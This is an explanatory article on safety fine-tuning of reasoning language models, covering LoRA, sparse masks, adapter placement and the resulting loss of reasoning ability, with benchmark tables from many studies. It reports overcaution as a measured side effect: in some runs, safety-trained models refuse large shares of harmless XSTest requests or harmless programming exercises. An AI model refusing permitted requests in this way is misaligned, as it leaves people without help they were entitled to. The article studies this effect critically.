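# Restricting fine-tuning to chosen weights: how it is done and whether it preserves reasoning

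## Why safety training can damage reasoning, and what it means to restrict an update

Fine-tuning is further training that gives a working language model a particular behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. A thousand examples can be enough. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices, and the weights that shape a refusal also help solve equations. Safety training can therefore make a model worse at mathematics or science, a loss researchers call the *safety tax*. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces an older name, *alignment tax*, to a 2021 paper.

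*Full fine-tuning* can change every weight in the model. One remedy is to use a *restricted update* instead, which changes only some weights, or allows changes only in some directions, in the hope that the rest of the model keeps working as before. Whether it does depends on which weights the experimenter picks, and it is not obvious that a careful choice beats a random one.

### The parts of a transformer

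Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. A few dozen layers then revise these vectors in turn. Each layer has two blocks.

The attention block moves information between tokens. Its query and key matrices produce vectors, and how closely they match determines how much information one token receives from another. The value matrix computes that information, and the output matrix maps the result back into the token's main vector. Several attention heads do this in parallel. In a model with 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, each head uses 128 rows of the query matrix and 128 columns of the output matrix. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values.

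The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. In one common design, the up projection widens the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The gate projection computes a second vector of the same length, which scales each of those numbers, and the down projection brings the result back to 4,096. Each of the 14,336 positions is a neuron, with one row in the gate matrix, one row in the up matrix and one column in the down matrix.

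An experimenter can train any of these pieces while keeping the others fixed. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have the same pieces. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models, apart from a few experimental designs.

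### SFT, DPO and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. For a request x and an example answer y, the loss is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y when the request is x. Training lowers the average loss over all examples. In safety training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and often also include harmless requests with helpful answers.

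Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same request, a chosen one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Its loss compares the model with a frozen reference copy from before this stage:

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|x)/p_ref(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one grows relative to the reference copy's. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much such training lowers general performance by subtracting the average score on general benchmarks after training from the average score before. Many developers run SFT first and DPO second.

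Both methods fix what the model should learn and leave open which weights should carry it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) settles the second matter. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The *rank*, r, is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the matrix. The experimenter also sets α, which scales the correction; dividing by r keeps the correction's size from depending mainly on the rank. B normally starts at zero, so that training begins from the unaltered model. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which writes the product as AB, gives the hypothesis behind the method, that the changes fine-tuning makes to a matrix have low rank anyway, so requiring low rank loses little. It counts saving memory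 as LoRA's main benefit. Some studies report that LoRA also protects old abilities as a side effect. LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, the size of each training step.

### Few trained numbers, few changed weights, low rank

"Only a small part of the model was trained" can mean three different things, which people often confuse. For example, a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights.

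A rank-1 LoRA trains one column b of 4,096 numbers and one row a of 4,096 numbers, 8,192 in all. The correction to the weight in row i and column j is bᵢ times aⱼ times α, so all 16.8 million weights change unless some of these numbers are zero. A *sparse update* instead uses a *mask*, a list of zeros and ones marking which weights may change. A mask that covers 0.75% of the matrix lets about 126,000 weights change and leaves the other 16.65 million exactly as they were.

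| Update to the matrix | Numbers trained | Weights that can change | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 16,777,216 | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 16,777,216 | 16 |
| Random mask, 0.75% | about 126,000 | about 126,000 | 4,096 |
| One attention head (128 rows) | 524,288 | 524,288 | 128 |

The rank-16 LoRA and the random mask train almost the same number of weights, but their updates differ greatly in rank. The LoRA update has a rank of at most 16, while the mask scatters about 31 changes over each row, which almost certainly gives a matrix of full rank. Training a single head changes about 3% of the weights and falls between the two in rank, with a maximum of 128.

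A rank-1 update and a scattered mask preserve different things. When a vector x passes through the matrix, the rank-1 update adds b times the product a·x. If x is at right angles to a, that product is zero and the output is the same as before, even though every weight has changed. A scattered mask leaves more than 99% of the weights unchanged but slightly changes the output for practically every input. Neither method guarantees that an ability survives, because later layers receive the altered output whether or not their own weights were changed. Still, experiments show that a rank-1 LoRA can be enough to teach refusal.

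### The benchmarks

The same few tests recur in this literature. Five of them measure ability:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems in arithmetic that take several steps, 1,319 in the test set.
- MATH: competition mathematics, usually in a selection of 500 problems (MATH500).
- AIME: a hard American school competition; AIME24 means the 30 problems set in 2024.
- GPQA: graduate-level science questions with four options; the common "Diamond" subset has 198.
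- MMLU: multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, closer to a test of knowledge than of reasoning.

And three measure safety:

- StrongREJECT: 313 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.
- HarmBench: a collection of harmful requests, together with standard methods of attack.
- XSTest: harmless requests that sound dangerous, as a test of *over-refusal*, the refusal of requests that deserve an answer. A second part holds truly unsafe ones.

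On StrongREJECT and HarmBench, another model usually judges the answers. The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the tested model answers, so lower is safer. Some papers instead report the share of safe answers, where higher is safer, so readers need to check which score is used. They also need to check the size of the test, since a single problem on AIME is worth 3.3 points.

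### The experiment that named the safety tax

DeepSeek reports that it trained R1 first to reason and then to be helpful and harmless. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the later stage undoes part of the earlier one. They took three finished reasoning models with 32 billion weights each, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, which they say all descend from the same Qwen chat model. They then trained each one using SFT with full fine-tuning, making five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

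They tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the chain of thought before every refusal is one fixed sentence: "I should not answer this question!" They also drew 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain, an existing dataset with long and varied reasoning. In one example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, and the answer discusses the user's possible motives, the law and the harm of disclosure for several paragraphs before the refusal.

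To measure harm they put 1,000 requests from a dataset called BeaverTails to each model and counted the harmful answers. For s1.1-32B the scores, in per cent, were these:

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Reasoning average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
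| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut the reasoning average by 31 points, to below the chat model's score before any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the reasoning average by 7 points. The large differences in the AIME column reflect only 12, 4 and 9 problems solved out of 30. The drop on MATH500 after DirectRefusal is much stronger evidence because that test has 500 problems.

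For the other two models, GPQA is the only reasoning benchmark Huang and colleagues report. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point, or two questions, but reduced its harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain lowered LIMO's score by 8 points without making it safer (29.5% of its answers were harmful before and 30.5% after).

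The experiment shows the damage to reasoning more clearly than its cause. DirectRefusal teaches a model to stop thinking after one sentence, and the experiment had no comparison run on harmless examples in the same short format. Some of the "safety tax" may therefore come from the short format rather than the safety content. Huang and colleagues also tested only SFT and say their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

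### How large the tax is in 2026

Safety training can still easily cause severe losses in reasoning. When Xie and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal with the smaller s1.1-7B, the model's average over four reasoning tests fell from 57.8 to 18.5, while its safety score rose from 38.3 to 99.5. With a 32-billion-weight model, the reasoning average fell from 68.4 to 47.0.

Safety training did less damage to reasoning with some other models and data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied full fine-tuning with SafeChain data to five models. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, lost almost 13 points on an average of mathematics, science and coding tests. Qwen3-8B lost nothing (84.0 before, 84.3 after), but the training did not clearly make it safer, since its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 35.7%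 to 49.1%.

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) revisited DirectRefusal, using LoRA of rank 32 on the query and value matrices. Reasoning hardly suffered in the Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 8 billion weights, and the largest gained about two points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B lost nearly five. The training also did damage that mathematics tests alone would not have shown. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests rose from 0.4% to 37.6%, and the 1.7B model refused 61.6% of them after training.

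Two other results count against concluding that LoRA removes most of the tax. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form, reasoning stayed at 58.0, but the safety score also stayed at 38.3, so the model had learned nothing from the training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning when SFT was followed by DPO. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 71.1 to 69.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 61.2 with LoRA. On GPQA the LoRA model scored 10.3, well below the 25 expected from guessing, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer and may not have lost the underlying ability.

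Evidence from the largest models is limited. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) safety-trained the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 with a method designed to avoid the tax, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about long reasoning. *SAVeR²* also reports that six other safety methods lowered a 14-billion-weight model's general ability by between 0.2 and 9 points, depending on the method.

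Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluation and safety training fail, advises against assuming so, and the range of results supports that advice. The loss in reasoning depends on the combination of model, examples and training recipe, and it is close to zero for some combinations.

### Reading a trade-off between two scores

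When models are compared on two scores, there is often no single best model. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The models that no other model dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, which *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on self-improving systems, describes as the points where any gain in capability reduces alignment to some extent. All four rows for s1.1-32B in the table lie on such a frontier because each is either safer or better at reasoning than any other. LIMO after SafeChain does not, because the untreated LIMO is both safer and better at reasoning.

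Comparing whole training runs is more informative than comparing their end points. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), which studies side effects on a model's values rather than on its reasoning, takes six saved versions of a model from an SFT run and six from a DPO run, and joins the undominated versions of each into a curve. A method whose curve lies beyond the other's offers a better trade-off, but if two end points lie on the same curve, one run may simply have stopped earlier. Restricted updates are easy to misjudge in this way, because a model that has barely changed, as in the extreme case of the failed QLoRA run, will keep its reasoning.

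### Gradient conflict, and what a mask does to it

The most common explanation of the tax starts from the gradient. For a given loss, the gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and a training step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. Call the gradient of the safety loss g_s, that of the reasoning loss g_r, and the size of the step η. A pure safety step then changes the reasoning loss by about

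−η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where the brackets mean: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the products. If the sum is positive, the safety step helps reasoning too. If it is negative, the step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. This is *gradient conflict*, and Sun, Liu and colleagues derive the tax of a single step from it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, who build on the same idea, present it as one mechanism among several. They also name the choice of data, badly specified objectives, the calibration of refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks. Training text that is unlike the model's own writing is another strong candidate.

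When a mask restricts the update, the sum in the formula runs only over the weights that may change. If the mask picks 0.75% of the weights at random, the harm to reasoning per step falls, on average, to 0.75% of what it was. The safety gain per step, which is η times the sum of the squared entries of g_s, falls by the same proportion. So for small steps of plain gradient descent, a random mask slows both effects equally and does not change how much reasoning is lost for a given gain in safety. A chosen mask can reduce that loss if it finds weights that matter for safety and for which the product of the safety and reasoning gradients is not negative.

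The arithmetic is only a first guess, because real training takes thousands of steps, uses optimizers that rescale each weight's change, and can make up for a small mask by changing the permitted weights more. It still explains why a method should be compared with a *random control*, a run that trains the same number of weights chosen at random. To show that its choice of weights helps, the method has to preserve more reasoning than the random control at the same level of safety.

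## Which matrices LoRA is attached to in ordinary fine-tuning

LoRA can add a correction to any weight matrix in a transformer, so its users have to choose which matrices to adapt. The common choices come from work on efficient training rather than safety, and some safety researchers have kept them. The *ThinkSafe* runs, for example, adapted the query and value matrices, which were already the default in 2021.

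### The original study

In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) wanted to adapt GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, without storing another 350 gigabytes for each new task. They added corrections only to attention matrices and froze the MLP blocks "both for simplicity and parameter-efficiency", leaving tests of the MLP to future work. In most experiments they adapted only the query and value matrices. At rank 4, this reduced the file for each task to about 35 megabytes.

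"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" compares the attention matrices by holding the number of trained parameters at about 18 million and dividing them among the matrices in several ways. GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, so a rank-8 correction to one matrix in every layer takes 2 × 12,288 × 8 × 96 parameters, or about 18.9 million. The same total allows rank 4 when two matrices per layer are corrected, and rank 2 when all four are. One test was WikiSQL, in which the model turns an English question into a database query. WikiSQL scores vary by about half a point from run to run.

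| Matrices adapted in each layer | Rank | WikiSQL accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 8 | 70.4 |
| Query and key | 4 | 71.4 |
| Query and value | 4 | 73.7 |
| Query, key, value and output | 2 | 73.7 |

Rank mattered much less than the choice of matrix. Adapting the query and value matrices together scored 73.4 at rank 1 and 73.5 at rank 64, while adapting the query matrix alone scored no higher than 70.5 at any rank. Hu and colleagues concluded that it is better to adapt more kinds of matrix at a low rank than one kind at a higher rank. They did not expect a very low rank to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language the model had not been trained on.

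The comparison had no MLP run, so it could not show that attention is a better place for LoRA than the MLP layers. People still came to cite it as evidence that it is. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, summarise the 2021 advice as "attention placement generally performs best". The comparison also measured only the new task, so it did not show what GPT-3 lost in learning it.

### The move to all linear layers

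By 2024 the default had changed. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) describe adapting every matrix in both blocks as best practice, citing the QLoRA paper among others. They also trained Llama-2-7B on programming exercises with corrections on attention, on the MLP or on both. Attention alone did worst on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and most of the benefit of adapting everything came from the MLP. However, they compared placements at equal rank, which gives the larger MLP matrices more trained numbers.

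The AI company Thinking Machines removed that imbalance in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). In Llama-3.1-8B, it compared attention-only LoRA at rank 256 with MLP-only LoRA at rank 128, which train about 0.25 and 0.24 billion parameters respectively, and tried a range of learning rates for each. Attention-only LoRA still learned clearly less. Applying LoRA to both attention and the MLP did no better than applying it to the MLP alone. The ranking was the same on a small reasoning dataset, in reinforcement learning on MATH, and in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token.

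Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation. A small training step on one example changes the model's answer to another by an amount that depends on the same sum of gradient products that determines gradient conflict. The MLP blocks hold most of the weights and usually contribute most of that sum, so training starts differently from full fine-tuning when LoRA isn't attached to them. If this is right, the placement that learns fastest may also be able to disturb old abilities the most.

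Fine-tuning only the attention matrices can still change a model's behaviour through its frozen MLPs. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) attached LoRA only to the query, key and value matrices, then intervened on the output of one block at a time. The MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect and attention for 41.6%, because the altered attention output flows into later MLPs.

### An exception in small hybrid models

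Some recent models mix ordinary attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested two such hybrids, each with fewer than a billion weights, and found the opposite ranking. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 29.7% of GSM8K test problems before fine-tuning. After training on 2,000 GSM8K problems, it solved 39.8% with LoRA on its attention layers, 38.3% with LoRA on the MLP and 37.5% with LoRA everywhere. Falcon-H1-0.5B reached 55.5% with attention-only LoRA and 50.4% with LoRA everywhere.

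The lead in the Qwen model is six problems at most, since the test sets had between 128 and 256 problems. Each placement was trained only once, and all used the same learning rate. Adapting attention or the MLP alone improved the Qwen model's score, but adapting both together cut it to 14.8%, which suggests unstable training.

Borobia and colleagues also measured forgetting, with mixed results, though they conclude that attention-only placement protects best against it. After training on general chat data, the Qwen model's GSM8K score fell from 29.7% to 25.8% with attention-only LoRA and to 14.5% with MLP-only LoRA. After training on code, the score was slightly higher with MLP-only (20.3%) than with attention-only (18.4%). Attaching LoRA everywhere gave the lowest score both times, 14.1% after chat data and 7.8% after code.

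In one study, adapting only the recurrent layers halved a Qwen model's GSM8K score, even though the model was being trained on GSM8K. This harm may not occur in larger hybrid models or on other tasks. *Auto-Features* (2026), a paper on extracting car features from text, compared attaching LoRA to every linear matrix of Qwen3.5-4B with attaching it to all but those in the recurrent layers. The scores were nearly identical, at 64.54% and 64.49%.

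### Choosing the matrices automatically

The best placement seems to vary with the model and the task, so several groups have tried to compute it before training. In *PLoP*, Hayou and colleagues run some of the task's text through the model and divide the length of each matrix's output vectors by the length of its outputs for random input vectors of the same length. Training tends to align a matrix with its inputs, which lengthens its outputs. A kind of matrix with a low ratio is therefore not yet well fitted to this text, and *PLoP* puts LoRA there. The method takes little compute because it needs no gradients.

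Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, use gradients instead. Because B starts at zero, a change to A does nothing at first and only B receives a gradient. This gradient is the matrix's own gradient multiplied by α/r and by the random numbers in A. Averaging its squared size over all random starts gives a score for each matrix:

score = (α/r)² · (r / 3n) · S

Here n is the number of columns in the matrix and S is the average squared size of the matrix's gradient over a few dozen examples. With α and r held fixed, the score depends only on S/n.

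The scores were very uneven. In Qwen3-8B, the down projection of layer 6 scored highest, with 15 to 18% of the total, though it is only one of 252 candidate matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, the down projection of layer 1 scored highest. Each model's highest-scoring matrix stayed the same across four training datasets and from the first training step to the last.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a single rank-64 correction on that one matrix. In the Llama model, this meant training 1.2 million parameters, compared with 168 million for LoRA everywhere. After training on 100,000 general instructions, the Llama model's GSM8K score fell from 85.3 to 77.9 with LoRA everywhere but only to 84.9 with the single correction. After mathematics training, both methods raised MATH500 from 43.2 to about 48, while GSM8K fell to 81.5 with LoRA everywhere and rose to 86.4 with the single correction. In this model,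 the single correction seems to have preserved GSM8K performance without giving up the gain on MATH500. The benefit was much smaller in Qwen3-8B, where general instruction training lowered GSM8K from 93.8 to 92.0 with LoRA everywhere and to 92.6 with the single correction.

They also tried other placements in the Llama model. In this table, the MMLU and TruthfulQA scores come from the general instruction runs, and the MATH500 scores come from the mathematics runs. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

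| Where LoRA was added | Score relative to the peak | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | – | 64.2 | 50.4 | 43.2 |
| Down projection, layer 1 | 1.00 | 64.1 | 56.9 | 48.2 |
| Value matrix, layer 0 | 0.58 | 63.9 | 49.3 | 45.8 |
| Value matrix, layer 9 | 0.11 | 59.3 | 43.1 | 47.4 |
| Output matrix, layer 11 | 0.11 | 58.4 | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| All attention matrices | – | 63.0 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
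| All MLP matrices | – | 63.7 | 39.7 | 47.4 |

The correction to the output matrix in layer 11 has fewer than half as many trained numbers as the one in layer 1, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by almost six points. Training less of the model therefore does not guarantee less damage. The main weakness of the comparison is that every placement used the same default learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the range Biderman and colleagues usually found best for LoRA.

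Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, included a random control, which comparisons of a few hand-picked matrices lack. They put LoRA on all linear layers, froze A and trained only a fixed number of entries of B. In one version they drew these entries at random. In another they chose the entries with the largest average gradient over a small sample of examples, so an entry whose gradient kept changing sign scored low.

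The choice of entries made little difference in SFT but a large one in reinforcement learning. With SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 61.6 with 50,000 random entries, 61.9 with chosen entries and 62.4 with ordinary LoRA. With reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the same model's score rose from 9.5 to 9.8 with 10,000 random entries, 64.2 with 10,000 chosen entries and 62.8 with ordinary LoRA.

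Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to how consistent the gradient's direction is from step to step. In SFT on this model, the gradients at different steps pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical), so almost any entry kept moving the same way. In reinforcement learning the similarity was 0.04, and the changes to most entries cancelled out. The chosen entries clustered in the value, output and down matrices. The gap between random and chosen entries was also smaller in models that already had instruction training. Training random entries raised Llama-3.2-3B's MATH500 score from 43.6 to 50.2, and training chosen ones raised it to 50.8.

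Much safety training is SFT, and in SFT a random choice of weights is evidently hard to beat for learning the new behaviour. These scores do not show whether a deliberately chosen subset keeps more of the old abilities.

### What LoRA preserved in 2024

The belief that LoRA protects old abilities rests largely on a study by Biderman and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, with LoRA on all matrices at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and compared the results with full fine-tuning. Some runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of plain text. Others used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on roughly 100,000 or more questions with answers. The researchers measured retained ability as the average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, and the new skill on HumanEval or GSM8K.

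These are the continued-pretraining results, with LoRA at rank 256 and the best new-skill score each method reached:

| Training text | Retained, LoRA | Retained, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.617 | 0.545 | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics | 0.616 | 0.613 | 0.203 | 0.293 |

On code, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less. On mathematics, the two forgot nearly the same amount, and full fine-tuning learned far more. The mathematical text was largely English sentences, so it was probably close to the model's earlier training data. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

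The paper's strongest evidence for LoRA comes from SFT on code, where rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval (0.498 against 0.497) and still forgot less. LoRA's lower forgetting there was therefore not just a result of learning less. In mathematics SFT, the two methods had similar retention scores, 0.567 and 0.559, after sixteen passes over the data. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less, and the paper describes rank as a way to adjust this trade-off. None of the three retention tests requires a long chain of reasoning, so the findings are only indirect evidence about the safety tax.

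### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for a difference in the weights themselves. Their tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input along the direction v, multiplies it by the strength σ, and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. The u directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the v directions. The pieces with the largest σ contribute most to the output.

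To find out whether fine-tuning has added something foreign, they proceed as follows:

1. Decompose the matrix as it was before fine-tuning and as it is afterwards.
2. Take the ten strongest u directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compare each one with every u direction of the original matrix, using cosine similarity.
4. If even the closest match falls below a chosen threshold, count the direction as an *intruder dimension*.
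5. Repeat this for every matrix and add up the counts.

A direction can resemble none of the originals even though together they span the whole space. For example, a vector with equal components along 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder among the top ten, even with lenient thresholds. It made small adjustments to existing components. LoRA produced many intruders at ranks up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B, though not at rank 2,048 in the mathematics model. Intruders gradually strengthen during training and move up the order.

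Intruders and forgetting rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in RoBERTa-base, an older model with 125 million weights, and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the σ of the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ between 0 and 1, leaving everything else unchanged. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting, measured as loss on pretraining text, and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. When they weakened an original direction of similar strength instead, forgetting increased. This is fairly convincing evidence that intruders cause forgetting, since it shows that the improvement did not come merely from shrinking a large piece of the matrix.

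The same experiments show that LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning, for example when the learning rate is too high. Among rank-8 runs on RoBERTa-base with different learning rates, the highest rate produced many intruder dimensions and more forgetting than the full fine-tuning run, with no matching gain in test accuracy.

The scaling constant α also affects forgetting. With α = 2r, the factor α/r in LoRA's formula is 2 at every rank. With α fixed at 8, the factor shrinks as the rank grows, reaching 1/32 at rank 256. Both settings reached about the same accuracy on the target task, but with α = 8, intruders appeared at every rank and the models forgot more.

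LoRA did even worse when trained on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA forgot the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, with the most forgetting at the lowest ranks.

### How much rank, placement and learning rate explain

Of the three explanations for why LoRA forgets less, the learning rate has the strongest support. Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning only at the learning rate where each learned best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces their result with that method, but not when it varies the rate. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less, and in the paper's experiments, for every LoRA run, some full fine-tuning run learned more and forgot less. This suggests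 that much of LoRA's reputation for preserving old abilities comes from comparing the two methods at only one learning rate each.

Using the same learning rate for both methods would also be unfair, because Thinking Machines and Biderman and colleagues agree that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. At full fine-tuning's rate, LoRA tends to learn too little, which is partly why the model keeps its old abilities. Similar mistakes have made new versions of LoRA look better than they are. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten LoRA methods and attributes a false sense of progress to badly set rates. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found that well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most of its variants.

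Still, the learning rate cannot fully explain forgetting. *GAIN* (2026) describes LoRA training at a rate low enough that learning one subject caused almost no forgetting, but after eight subjects in sequence, average forgetting had reached 10.2%. This fits the way intruder dimensions accumulated in RoBERTa.

Rank, like the learning rate, partly controls the size of the change. *CapTrack* (2026), which measures forgetting across many abilities, found that raising either one had much the same result, more learning and less stability. But rank also affects the shape of the change, which can reverse its effect on forgetting. Low ranks led to the least forgetting in most of the 2024 single-subject runs, but to the most in the six-task sequence. The right α is also disputed. Biderman and colleagues found α = 2r crucial at rank 256 whatever the learning rate, whereas Thinking Machines kept α at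 32 for all ranks and could not improve on it.

The evidence on forgetting is thinnest for placement. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for each placement but measured only how well the model learned. Zhang and colleagues and Borobia and colleagues measured old abilities and found differences of several points between placements, but both teams made their main comparisons at a single default learning rate. A rate that suits one matrix may be too high for 224 at once, so some of the damage they attribute to broad placement could come from the rate. Separating the two effects would require testing every placement across a full range of learning rates and measuring old and new abilities in each run.

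## Training refusal with a rank-one adapter

Most researchers who study how much a model forgets under LoRA train it on code, mathematics or general instructions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used LoRA to teach refusal. They report that it made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did while leaving their reasoning almost intact, even at rank 1. The January 2026 version of the paper adds a mathematical theory of when this should work.

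### The experiment

The three models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained each one on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning score by 31 points. They made five passes over the data with full fine-tuning and ten with LoRA, and tested the model after every pass. In the main runs, LoRA had rank 1 and α = 16 and was applied only to the MLP matrices, which gave the 14B model about 2.7 million trained parameters.

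The safety tests were 310 StrongREJECT requests and a set from BeaverTails covering 14 kinds of harm. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model built for this purpose, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The reasoning tests were AIME24, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The score for each problem was the share of eight sampled answers that were correct.

In the paper's plots, a higher safety score must mean a safer model, because the untreated models score low and the safety-trained ones score high. The paper's text defines the score the opposite way, as the share of answers judged harmful.

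Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but cut their reasoning scores. LoRA reached similar safety with reasoning close to the original. The pattern was the same on both safety tests. With LoRA, the 14B model lost a little on the two coding tests and the 8B model lost a little on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly. The paper reports these results only in plots, so the sizes of the differences are approximate.

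Some of the drop in coding scores after full fine-tuning probably came from refusals rather than lost reasoning. The standard test software starts every answer with a line announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that line, partly because it led the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. A model that refuses a harmless programming exercise scores zero on it even if it could have solved it. The experiment did not include a test of over-refusal such as XSTest, so it is unclear how much of LoRA's advantage is preserved reasoning and how much is fewer needless refusals.

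### Which rank, which matrix, which layers

The 14B model also served for a series of smaller comparisons. Each setting produced ten saved models, one per pass, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared the Pareto frontiers of these sets. Rank 1 gave the best frontier on AIME and one of the best on GPQA. They then kept rank 1 and varied the place:

| Where the rank-1 LoRA was added | Numbers trained | Trade-off between safety and reasoning |
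|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP, all layers | 4.3 million | about the same as MLP alone |
| MLP, all layers | 2.7 million | good |
| Up projection, all layers | 0.9 million | better than the whole MLP |
| Gate projection, all layers | 0.9 million | worse |
| Down projection, all layers | 0.9 million | worse |
| Up projection, layers 5–20 | 0.3 million | worse than layers 17–32 |
| Up projection, layers 17–32 | 0.3 million | matches all layers on AIME and GPQA, slightly behind on code |
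| Up projection, layers 25–40 | 0.3 million | worse than layers 17–32 |

The smallest successful setting trains about 0.002% as many numbers as the model has weights. Those 300,000 numbers can still alter 1.1 billion weights.

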